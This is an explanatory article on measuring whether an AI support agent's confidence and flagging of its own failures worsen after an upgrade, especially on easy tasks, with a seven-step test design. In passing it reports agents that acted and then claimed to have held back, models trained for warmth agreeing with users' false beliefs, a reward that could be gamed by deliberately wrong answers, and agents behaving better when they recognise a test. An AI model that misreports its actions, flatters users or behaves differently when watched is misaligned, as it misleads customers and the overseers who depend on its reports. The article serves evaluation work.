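After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. This second stage, *post-training*, can damage calibration. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before post-training, the probabilities the model gave to its answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often those answers were right, but they matched much less well afterwards. The result is weak evidence of how post-training affects a current agent's stated confidence, because it concerns token probabilities on single questions in an older model.

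Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest that post-training has become better at tempering overconfidence, though they note that they can't confirm this because the companies' methods are secret. The two τ-bench upgrades above give this explanation little support, since the agents' success rates rose while their average confidence seems to have stayed the same. The explanation is more plausible for Claude Opus 4.7, which is underconfident on GAIA. Higher accuracy alone could account for that only if its predecessor's stated confidence was already below Opus 4.7's success rate.

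Changing an agent's tone may also affect the accuracy of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies. The retrained models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on several tasks, and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Their results on standard capability tests were largely unchanged. The experiment measured wrong answers, not calibration, but it is relevant to support agents. If the travel company asked for a friendlier tone in an upgrade, it might see the usual success rate on its test tasks and miss that the agent now agrees with upset customers who are wrong about the refund policy.

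Developers can also train for calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, published in 2025, Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence *q* with each answer and rewarded it with

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* equals *p*. With a 60% chance of being right, a model earns 0.36 on average if it states 0.60 and only about 0.24 if it states 0.95. Under an ordinary reward for right answers it would earn 0.60 whatever confidence it stated, so it would have no reason to state an accurate one.

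The best average reward is *p*², so the model still gains from being right more often. This incentive depends on the kind of penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, a model with a 30% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.31 for an honest attempt. It could get a reward of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on single questions, mainly in mathematics and general knowledge. It improved calibration substantially without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. Training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse on the unfamiliar kinds. Hathidara's later experiment with agents had a more modest result. It lowered ECE but showed little sign of better discrimination between attempts at the same household task. Both methods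 also require a record of whether each attempt succeeded, so a travel company that wanted to train its agent this way would first have to find out which of its closed refund cases were wrong, including the ones nobody had checked.

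## Why can worse calibration on easy tasks go unnoticed?

The travel company's staff don't check ordinary refunds, because the agent nearly always gets them right. If an upgrade makes the agent worse at recognising the few it gets wrong, the company may not find out until customers complain. Failures on easy tasks are too rare to change an average score much, and an improvement on hard tasks can offset their effect.

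Public tests rarely reveal the problem either, because evaluators lose interest in tasks that most models pass. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward harder and longer tasks as models approach the top scores on existing benchmarks.

### Four meanings of "easy"

A task can be easy in the sense that people find it easy, the agent has solved it before, the agent rates it as easy, or its result is easy to check. A seat change is probably easy in all four senses, but they can conflict, for example when a customer wants a refund for a cancelled flight that they paid for partly with a voucher, so part of the money should go back to the voucher.

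| Meaning of "easy" | Is this refund easy? |
|---|---|
| Easy for people | Yes. Staff do several a day and rarely get one wrong. |
| Solved before by the agent | No. The old version got it right in only two of five test runs. |
| Rated easy by the agent | Yes. It looks like any other refund, and the agent rates its difficulty at 2 out of 10. |
| Cheap to check | No. The log shows that a refund went out, but someone has to find the original payment to see whether the agent split it correctly. |

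A team would include this refund if it asked its staff for easy tasks, but not if it chose them using old test results.

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) estimated from people's expectations that about 97% of people would fail to rearrange "elmtweoascnednkg" into an English word. But once someone suggests "acknowledgements", anyone can check it by comparing the letters.

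A change that makes a task easier for people can also make it harder for a model. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind changed well-known puzzles so that the answers were trivial. The models did very well on the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals.

Past success is an imperfect guide too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with several layers of exceptions, and some of the results did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and testing software. Small changes in wording can also change the results. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 followed word-count instructions 96% of the time, but only 88% when it also had to succeed on close variants of the prompt. For the smaller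 Qwen3-32B, the figure fell from 83% to 40%.

A team planning an upgrade can usefully define an easy task as one that it expects the agent to complete and would not normally check, according to a rule fixed before anyone tests the new version. Without a fixed rule, the team might decide afterwards that the tasks the new version failed were hard ones. Any of the four meanings can go into that rule, but some carry more risk than others. If a result is quick to check, the company can have a program check every case. The voucher refund is more dangerous because it looks easy but takes a person several minutes to verify.

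### When most cases are easy

The support agent's figures have so far treated all cases alike. Now suppose that 80% of the company's cases are easy and 20% are hard, and consider a different upgrade. The old version succeeds on 98% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. It flags half of its easy failures and 80% of its hard ones. The new version succeeds on 97% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. It still flags 80% of its hard failures, but only 10% of its easy ones. Over 10,000 cases:

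| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on 8,000 easy cases | 160 | 240 |
| – flagged | 80 | 24 |
| – unflagged | 80 | 216 |
| Failures on 2,000 hard cases | 1,200 | 600 |
| – flagged | 960 | 480 |
| – unflagged | 240 | 120 |
| Overall success rate | 86.4% | 91.6% |
| Overall unflagged failures | 320 (3.2%) | 336 (3.4%) |

On easy cases, the unflagged failure rate rises from 1.0% to 2.7%. The overall rate hardly moves, because the new version leaves 136 more easy failures unflagged but 120 fewer hard ones. The overall success rate also rises by more than five percentage points, so most teams would approve the upgrade.

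Most of those 136 come from worse self-assessment. If the new version still flagged half of its easy failures, its lower success rate would add only 40. The agent would previously have flagged the other 96.

A company that checks hard cases carefully is worse affected. Suppose staff check every hard case, whether or not the agent flags it, and catch every mistake. The agent's improvement on hard cases then saves staff some corrections but doesn't change what customers receive. Only the unflagged errors on easy cases reach customers, and these rise from 0.8% to 2.2% of all cases.

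A team that tracked the overall share of failures flagged would see it drop from 76% to 60%. The share would have dropped to 71% even if the flag rates hadn't changed, because fewer of the failures are now hard ones, which the agent is good at flagging. The team can't tell this part of the drop from the rest unless it separates easy cases from hard ones.

Even then, with only 100 tasks in the same proportions, the team would expect about two easy failures from either version, which is too few to show whether the agent still flags half of them.

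### Why ECE hardly moves

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), assume again that both versions only record 0.95 or 0.60 and flag 10% of their successes.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all cases | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| ECE, easy cases | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| AUROC, all cases | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, easy cases | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Unflagged share of easy failures | 50% | 90% |

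On easy cases, the new version flags its failures no more often than its successes, so its AUROC on those cases is 0.5, exactly chance level. Yet its ECE improves, both overall and on the easy cases.

One reason is that ECE gives every case the same weight, and only 96 cases in 10,000 have lost their flag. Each of them moves from the group at 0.60 to the group at 0.95. Because the outcome of a failure is 0, this changes the total gap by at most 0.60 in one group and 0.95 in the other. The largest possible effect on ECE is therefore

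96 × (0.60 + 0.95) / 10,000 = 0.015

The improvement on hard cases can easily outweigh that.

ECE can even improve when an agent flags fewer of its mistakes. If the new version still flagged half of its easy failures, its results at 0.95 confidence would be right 97.2% of the time, so it would be slightly underconfident there. Instead, it gives 96 more of those failures a confidence of 0.95, which lowers the success rate to 96.1%, closer to the stated confidence. As a result, ECE is 0.016 rather than the 0.019 it would be if the agent still flagged half of its easy failures.

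Calculating ECE separately for easy cases is still worthwhile, but the result depends on the exact scores. If both versions recorded 0.99 instead of 0.95, ECE on easy cases would worsen from 0.034 to 0.055, while overall ECE would still improve from 0.052 to 0.031.

Pooling hides similar differences in real systems. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) evaluated models that choose among fixed options, using 11 sources of questions. The largest model's ECE was 0.016 when he pooled all the answers, but 0.035 when he calculated ECE for each source and averaged the results, weighted by number of questions. On a Norwegian quiz, it was 0.091. The model was overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others, so these errors partly cancelled in the pooled figure.

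ECE is even less informative when an agent is almost always certain. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small model that runs on users' own devices and whose confidence averaged 98.8%. Its ECE was 0.70 because it was usually wrong, and its AUROC was 0.47, about chance. On easy tasks the same habit would look like good calibration, because an agent that reports 98.8% confidence on every task and succeeds on 97% of them has an ECE of only about 0.02.

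### Failures on elementary questions

The support agent's numbers are invented, but real capable models do still fail on easy tasks, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark, which Google DeepMind and other Google teams published in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

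The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each of the 18 models attempted them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They succeeded at least once in every family, and succeeded on every attempt in 80.5% to 92.4% of families. Across the 18 models, the difference between these two scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least.

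A low failure rate is enough to produce much of the gap for the best models. A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, independently of the others, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The failures are therefore less alarming than they may seem from the second score, but a company handling thousands of easy cases would still see them every day.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing something in an image. More reasoning time helped the models far less with those than with questions about text and symbols. A support agent that reads only text may therefore do better than these figures suggest, but one that reads photographs of boarding passes may not.

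Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt in their benchmark only if at least one of five current models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers agreed that such a failure would look absurd. This selection makes the benchmark useful for finding weaknesses, but its failure rates are probably higher than those on easy tasks in general. It also uses single questions rather than multi-step tasks.

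All these scores measure correctness, and none uses the model's confidence. The results show that models fail on some easy tasks, but they don't show whether the models expressed uncertainty when they failed, as a model that miscounted the mugs may have done.

### An irrelevant detail

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) bears more directly on self-assessment. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a red herring. The red herring was an irrelevant passage of about 37 words that didn't change the correct answer. The models answered every version five times. Adding the red herring lowered their success rate, averaged over two ways of asking, from 59% to 46%.

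In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The next table groups the results by the model's difficulty rating for the original version. I calculated the last column from the other two.

| Model's rating of the original problem | Right without the red herring | Right with it | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% |
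| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% |

The red herring lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on the problems that the models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall below zero. Even without the red herring, 42% of model-problem pairs in the hardest group had no right answers, compared with 14% in the easiest group.

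The share of right answers lost avoids that problem, and it also falls as rated difficulty rises. But the pattern may still be partly due to which problems are in each group. When Akimitsu kept only the pairings where the model had solved the original at least half the time, the trend was half as steep and no longer statistically significant.

"Easy" here means only that the model rated the problem as easy. Most people would find these problems hard, and the models got a third of the "easiest" ones wrong even without a red herring. The models' ratings identified the hardest problems but were otherwise poor predictors of success, since the success rate was about 67% in both easier groups.

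The evidence for the title's claim about confidence is weak. The models rated the problems with red herrings 0.18 points easier, on average, than the originals, a small difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). This suggests that the models didn't recognise the passage as an obstacle. It can't show that they were more confident in their wrong answers, because Akimitsu did not ask them how likely their answers were to be right.

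The wrong answers looked much like right ones. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the models explained 92% of their answers to problems with red herrings and 93% of their answers to the originals. Their conclusions followed from their stated reasoning 85% and 86% of the time, respectively. On the problems with red herrings, they used about the same number of tokens and answered slightly faster. A company that monitored its agent's costs or skimmed its explanations would not have noticed a problem.

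The travel company's customers often add irrelevant details. For example, a customer asking for a refund might mention that the airline refunded her sister's ticket last week. Nobody has tested whether such details mislead a support agent in the same way, but the company could easily do so by adding them to requests that the agent normally handles correctly.

### Older models and newer ones

Zhou and colleagues had raised the concern about easy tasks in *Nature* in 2024. They tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. The models failed more often on tasks that people expected to be hard, but they also failed on very simple ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy tasks. (Science was an exception, where GPT-4 was almost perfect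 up to medium difficulty.)

Early models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle, which served as a rough warning. Later models usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and by GPT-4 they hardly ever avoided a question, so this warning had largely disappeared. The later models also didn't avoid hard questions consistently more often than easy ones.

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. People accepted few wrong answers on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where checking is straightforward. On the other tasks, even at low difficulty, they accepted too many wrong answers for their supervision to make the model safe to use. This supports the distinction between tasks that are easy to do and tasks that are easy to check. A customer-service manager, for example, might find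 a refund policy simple and still approve a refund for the wrong amount.

These models are old, and none used tools or the long reasoning of current systems. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of similar problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but described the examples as anecdotal.

Newer models fail easy tasks less often. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over six months but gives no figures. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive releases from OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and March 2026. With large computing budgets, the newer models usually solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. But all their tests were difficult, so they can't show whether performance on easy tasks improved as much.

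Upgrades don't always reduce avoidance. The newer Gemini model's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that an upgrade can also restore flags.

Some apparent failures on easy tasks are mistakes in the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected a set of simple benchmarks and found that, on most of them, faulty questions or answer keys had caused most of the errors. Almost every model still made some genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark. The travel company should therefore read each of its failures on easy tasks before drawing conclusions, which is manageable because there are so few.

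### Calibration is usually worse on hard tasks

Most published evidence suggests that hard tasks are the bigger problem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six question sets. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, and nearly all were underconfident on the easiest sets, which covered science trivia and reading comprehension.

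In one of the six sets, difficulty can be measured precisely. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With wider ranges, they tended to become underconfident. For reasoning models, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 percentage points with each 10-point increase in difficulty, compared with 7.3 points for ordinary chat models.

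People show the same pattern, and the simplest explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than success rate does. An agent that always reports 80% confidence would be underconfident by 17 points on easy tasks that it gets right 97% of the time, and overconfident by 40 points on hard tasks that it gets right 40% of the time.

The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reports that in early 2025 leading models answered fewer than 10% of the exam's questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80%. The exam's makers had selected questions that models got wrong, which made low accuracy inevitable and large overconfidence possible. Princeton's results on GAIA also showed modestly worse calibration on harder tasks.

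An agent's average confidence can't exceed its success rate by more than its failure rate, so the overconfidence gap on easy tasks is always small. At 97% success, it is at most 3 points. An agent can even be underconfident on average and still fail to flag nearly all its failures. The upgraded support agent has an average confidence of 91.5% on easy cases, well below its 97% success rate, yet it leaves 90% of its easy failures unflagged. The finding that models are underconfident on easy questions therefore doesn't rule out this problem.

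But the evidence does affect which results the company's staff should check. If they have time for only one kind, they should normally check the hard ones. Among the results that the new version delivers without a flag, about 8.7% of the hard ones and 3.0% of the easy ones are wrong, so a person would have to check 11 or 12 hard results to find one mistake, compared with about 33 easy ones. At $5 a check, the hard results are worth checking if a mistake costs more than about $58, and the easy results only if it costs more than about $167.

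Easy cases need separate measurement because nobody will check them routinely. They accounted for a quarter of the unflagged failures in the old version and nearly two-thirds in the new one, so a company that watched only the hard cases would now miss most of the errors its customers receive. Testing easy cases before each upgrade costs much less than checking all of them afterwards, and it would show whether the company should add an automatic check, such as a program that compares every voucher refund with the original payment.

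## How can a team build a test that exposes worse calibration on easy tasks?

The travel company can build the test from about 300 past requests, 200 easy and 100 hard. In the steps below, the team turns the easy requests into 1,000 tasks and 200 *planted cases*, which are ordinary-looking requests deliberately made impossible, so the right result is a flag. Each version of the agent attempts these and the 100 hard requests five times, for 13,000 runs in total.

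### Step 1: Fix the rule for "easy"

Before anyone runs the new version, the team writes down which requests count as easy. For example, a request might count as easy if it involves one booking paid for with one card, and the old version got that type of request right at least 95% of the time in last quarter's checks.

The rule for deciding which tasks are easy can't depend on the new version's results. If a task counted as easy only when the new version solved it, the easy group would contain no failures to study.

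The team can use the old version's past results to choose tasks, but it then has to run the old version again on those tasks for the comparison. Suppose both versions succeed on 90% of attempts at every task, and the team keeps only the tasks that the old version passed in a trial. If that trial also counts in the comparison, the old version scores 100% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally good.

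A rule based on the old version's confidence would be worse. If "easy" meant a confidence of at least 0.80, the team would leave out the failures that the old version flagged with lower confidence, and the test could hardly show that the new version is worse calibrated.

### Step 2: Sample from real traffic

The team draws the 200 easy requests at random from recent traffic, including cases that ended in a complaint. It also records each type of request's share of traffic. If 5% of easy requests are name corrections, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten. The team can include forty instead, as long as it weights the results by those shares.

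For example, suppose the new version leaves 12% of name corrections wrong and unflagged, compared with 1% of other easy requests. With forty name corrections in the sample, the raw average is 3.2%. The rate that customers would experience is about half that:

0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.55%

The team turns each request into a task on a copy of the booking system, restored to its state when the customer wrote. A language model plays the customer, as in τ-bench, because a recorded conversation would stop making sense as soon as the new version asked a different question. Staff then work out what the booking and payment records should contain when the task ends.

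### Step 3: Write close variants

An agent that handles a request correctly may fail a near copy of it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, published in December 2025, measured this with 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. A language model wrote nine variants of each. Three reworded the instruction, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed a detail such as the number of words. GPT-5 did best of the 46 models tested. It followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but followed an instruction and all nine of its variants only 78.4% of the time.

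As with *Humanity's First Exam*, much of that drop comes from having to succeed every time. But if GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing on each of ten tries, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so its failures seem to cluster on certain instructions. GPT-5 also passed the original and all three variants more often when the variants reworded the instruction (90.4%) than when they added a requirement (86.5%).

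Two small models in the study also rated their confidence in following each prompt from 0 to 9. These ratings were barely better than chance at distinguishing the prompts the models followed from those they didn't, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.52. If the support agent has the same weakness, it may not flag failures caused by small changes in wording.

Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents coped well with technical faults but were still sensitive to rewording. The travel company could write four variants of each request, for a total of 1,000 easy tasks. Two would reword the request, one would add an irrelevant detail, such as a sister's refund, and one would change a detail, such as asking for two seats instead of one. The last variant needs a new correct answer. The analysis has to treat the five versions of a request as one family because they are not independent tests.

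### Step 4: Plant cases that the agent should flag

Even 1,000 easy tasks give the team few failures to study. An agent with a 97% success rate will fail about 30 of them in a single run through the set. If its true rate of flagging failures is 50%, chance alone could easily put the number flagged anywhere from 10 to 20. The test would probably still detect a drop in that rate to 10%, but it might miss a drop to 35%. Collecting 200 natural failures would take nearly 7,000 tasks, each with a checked answer. Running the 1,000 tasks five times gives about 150 failed runs, but many will repeat the same mistake.

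Planted cases solve this problem because every one of them gives the agent an occasion to raise a flag. The team makes one from each of the 200 original requests by changing a single detail:

| Kind | Planted case | Intact twin |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | The customer wants a refund, but the system has no payment for the booking. | The payment is on record. |
| False premise | The customer asks to move the return flight on a one-way ticket. | The ticket includes a return flight. |
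| Failing tool | The payment tool times out on every attempt. | The payment tool works. |

The unchanged requests are the twins. An agent that flags everything gets every planted case right, but it also wrongly flags every twin. The tool in the last row has to fail every time, because an agent that retries and succeeds has nothing to report.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 such pairs. A model scored on a pair only if it both completed the intact task and either declined the planted one or asked for clarification. A model that always acted or always refused would therefore score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the intact tasks but only 59.1% of the planted ones.

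Some newer versions improved on one side of the pairs and got worse on the other. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, they completed more of the intact tasks but declined fewer of the planted ones. In the Claude and Gemini families, they declined more of the planted ones. Where GPT-5 had completed the intact twin, it declined 66.5% of the planted cases, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5. (Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.)

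A team can also create impossible tasks automatically by removing the tools they require. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three models on tasks from four existing tests, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible. They then told nine models to check whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. On average, the best model wrongly carried on with 23.5% of these tasks and the worst with 73.9%. The travel company should give its agent this instruction only if the production prompt contains it. Otherwise, the test will overstate how often the agent raises a flag in normal use.

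The team needs both the tool log and the closing message to grade a planted case. In 17.8% of the planted runs in AgentAbstain, the agent took no harmful action but didn't say anything was wrong. The travel company should count such a run as unflagged, since its staff wouldn't learn of the problem. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the customer's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A flag after the cancellation still helps staff, but the customer may already have lost the seat, so the team should record whether the flag or the cancellation came first.

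A written rubric helps when a person or a language model has to judge the message. The rubric in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives the lowest score to an agent that continues as if the goal were achievable despite evidence that it isn't.

### Planted and natural failures

One objection is that planted cases test the wrong skill. An agent that notices a missing payment has recognised that a task is impossible, but many natural failures are mistakes in possible tasks, such as misreading a fare rule. An agent may be good at recognising impossible tasks and poor at noticing its own mistakes.

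The objection is valid for the flag rate itself. In AgentAbstain, the average score ranged from 28% on pairs where the planted case contained conflicting evidence to 67% on pairs where the planted case lacked a suitable tool. A team could therefore raise or lower its agent's flag rate just by planting different cases. Explicit error messages are probably the easiest to notice, as the study of fabrication after tool failures suggests.

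Planted cases are more useful for comparing two versions, since both face the same ones. But the comparison can still mislead if the new version is better at noticing missing records but worse at noticing its own mistakes.

The team can check the planted cases against real failures. It collects the old version's known mistakes from complaints and past checks and sorts them by cause. If a third of them involve a misread fare rule and no planted case does, the planted set is missing an important kind of mistake. The team could then plant an outdated fare rule with its expiry date visible. An agent that applied the rule would refund the wrong amount, but it could have caught the mistake by reading the date.

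Next, the team compares the flag rate on planted cases with the rate on the natural failures from step 3's tasks. If both rates fall after the upgrade, the planted cases support the result from the natural failures. If the rates move in opposite directions, the team should give more weight to the natural failures, even though there are few of them, and plant new cases that resemble them.

Staff can also read a mixture of planted and real requests and guess which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted requests are recognizably different from the real ones, and the agent may detect the difference too.

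### Step 5: Check the answers

A wrong answer key, like the grading errors described earlier, does the most harm on easy tasks, where real failures are rare.

Such mistakes are common in published tests. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, researchers at MIT corrected samples from 15 well-known benchmarks to produce *platinum benchmarks*. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected wrong recorded answers and removed questions that were unclear or contradictory, such as an arithmetic problem that gave the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end.

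Researchers removed 26 problems from a sample of 300 grade-school mathematics problems in the benchmark GSM8K and corrected the answer to another. Faulty questions and answers had caused 48% of the models' apparent errors on that sample and 77% on another set of simple word problems, but only 10% on a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. A team therefore can't assume that faulty questions and answers cause most failures on easy tasks.

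Errors in the answer key can also make an agent look badly calibrated. An agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks with those on the 26 that had passed an independent check. Accuracy was higher on the checked tasks, and calibration improved the most noticeably of the reliability measures.

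The travel company can use the MIT researchers' method on its own tasks. Staff read every case where either version's result differs from the expected result, without knowing which version produced it, and apply any correction to both versions. They should also read a sample of cases where both versions matched the expected result, because the method misses errors in the expected result that both versions share. Reading only the failures would also bias the scores, since corrections could turn failures into successes but never the reverse.

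Variants and planted cases need checking as well. In the instruction-following study, a language model with access to the grading code checked each variant, and it caught 2,997 of 3,000 variants that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. Cheng and colleagues had two people check 283 of their supposedly impossible tasks, and 94.7% were impossible. The solvable ones could distort a comparison, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around the obstacle. If the travel company removed the seat-change tool, the new version might cancel the booking and make a new one with the right seat. The test would count that as a missed flag, although the agent had done what the customer wanted.

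### Step 6: Run both versions side by side

Both versions attempt the same tasks with the same tools and the same simulated customer, and the team asks both for their confidence in the same way. The team should alternate between the versions instead of testing one in March and the other in May, so that any change to a tool affects both.

The team should test the whole agent, including its software. When Cheng and colleagues had one model plan and another carry out the plan, the agents continued with only 2.6% to 19.6% of the impossible tasks, depending on the pair of models.

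Running the same tasks on both versions also reveals *negative flips*, which are tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, measured them with a *negative flip rate*:

negative flip rate = negative flips / all tasks

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the *negative flip impact*, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. If the new version fails 30 of 1,000 easy tasks and the old one had solved 20 of those 30, the negative flip rate is 2% and the impact is 67%. The impact is more informative on easy tasks because the negative flip rate cannot exceed the new version's failure rate, which is small.

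Newer work divides by the old version's successes instead of by all tasks, so the rate is one minus Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports this rate for models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Qwen 3.0 got 22.6% of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had made correctly wrong. For the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, the rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so there is good reason to test with the production prompt.

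Negative flips can happen on very easy questions. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) describe a model that named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey. They studied updates to small open models and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers flipped. In image classification, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even images the old model classified with high confidence can flip. The team would therefore miss some negative flips if it retested only the cases where the old version was unsure.

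With one run per task, many flips are due to chance. If two identical agents each succeed on 97% of attempts at every task, about 29 of 1,000 tasks will look like negative flips (0.97 × 0.03), and about as many will flip the other way. The travel company can use its five runs to apply a stricter rule, counting a task as lost only if the old version got it right at least four times and the new one at most once. The two identical agents would produce almost no such tasks. A task that both versions solve half the time would still meet the rule in about 3.5% of tests.

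### Leaked tasks and recognisable tests

A model that saw the test tasks in training may succeed at them, and be right to be confident, even if it can't do similar tasks it hasn't seen. The newer model has had more opportunity to see the test tasks, so a leak would tend to make the upgrade look better than it is.

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the public tests they had adapted had leaked. They checked 100 runs that they had counted as correct answers to impossible tasks, and in 91 of them the model had called none of the required tools. But the count of correct answers looks unreliable, because for all nine models it equals the number of runs in which the model carried on at all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, solved 17% of the original τ-bench tasks but was credited with correct answers to 106 of the 107 impossible ones. Many of those answers were probably wrong, and memorised answers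 may be much rarer than they appear.

The travel company's requests are private, so they are less likely to leak into a model's training data. The bigger risk is probably that its engineers adjust the prompt until the agent passes the test tasks. The team can guard against this by keeping part of the set away from whoever writes the prompt and drawing fresh requests for every upgrade. If the new version does much better on the old tasks than on fresh ones from the same groups, the old tasks are no longer a fair test. Public tests have similar safeguards. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their benchmark and published only about a fifth of them, and Liu and colleagues built software that generates fresh pairs on demand.

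An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and take more care than it would with a real customer. Booking references like ABC123, or a simulated customer who is never impatient, could reveal the test. If the new version is better at spotting these clues, it may flag more cases in the test than it will in production, which would hide the problem the test is meant to find.

The team can use realistic names, dates and references in the test. It can also search the agent's messages for remarks about being tested, along with its reasoning if the provider shows it. A stronger check is to run the new version on live requests without letting it change any bookings. If it flags 10% of easy requests in the test but only 4% of similar live ones, the test is not measuring its normal behaviour. This check can't show how the agent responds to the result of a payment, because it isn't allowed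 to make one. Once the company starts using the new version, staff can check a small random sample of the easy cases it didn't flag.

### Step 7: Record every run

For each run, the team records the task and its group, the agent's version, the outcome, the agent's stated confidence and whether it raised a flag. If the agent gave no confidence, the team records it as missing instead of filling in a number.

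The table below is an example with invented results. It uses the same success and flag rates as the 10,000 cases in the previous section, but the results for planted cases are new. The easy sample matches the company's traffic, so it needs no weighting.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy tasks (5,000 runs)** | | |
| Right | 4,900 (98%) | 4,850 (97%) |
| Right but flagged | 490 | 485 |
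| Wrong and flagged | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong and unflagged | 50 (1.0%) | 135 (2.7%) |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Planted cases (1,000 runs)** | | |
| Flagged | 700 (70%) | 450 (45%) |
| – missing record (350 runs) | 280 (80%) | 210 (60%) |
| – false premise (350 runs) | 210 (60%) | 90 (26%) |
| – failing tool (300 runs) | 210 (70%) | 150 (50%) |
| **Intact twins (1,000 of the easy runs)** | | |
| Right and unflagged | 882 (88%) | 873 (87%) |
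| **Hard tasks (500 runs)** | | |
| Right | 200 (40%) | 350 (70%) |
| Right but flagged | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong and flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Wrong and unflagged | 60 (12%) | 30 (6%) |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **All traffic (80% easy, 20% hard)** | | |
| Right | 86.4% | 91.6% |
| Wrong and unflagged | 3.2% | 3.4% |

The last two rows weight the easy and hard results by their share of requests. They exclude the planted cases because those are far more common in the test than in real traffic.

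The upgrade loses 22 of the 1,000 easy tasks and gains 12 under the five-run rule. The new version fails 100 of its 110 runs on the lost tasks and flags four of those failures. Staff have had no reason to watch for mistakes on these tasks because the old version usually got them right.

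## How should a team read the results and decide on the upgrade?

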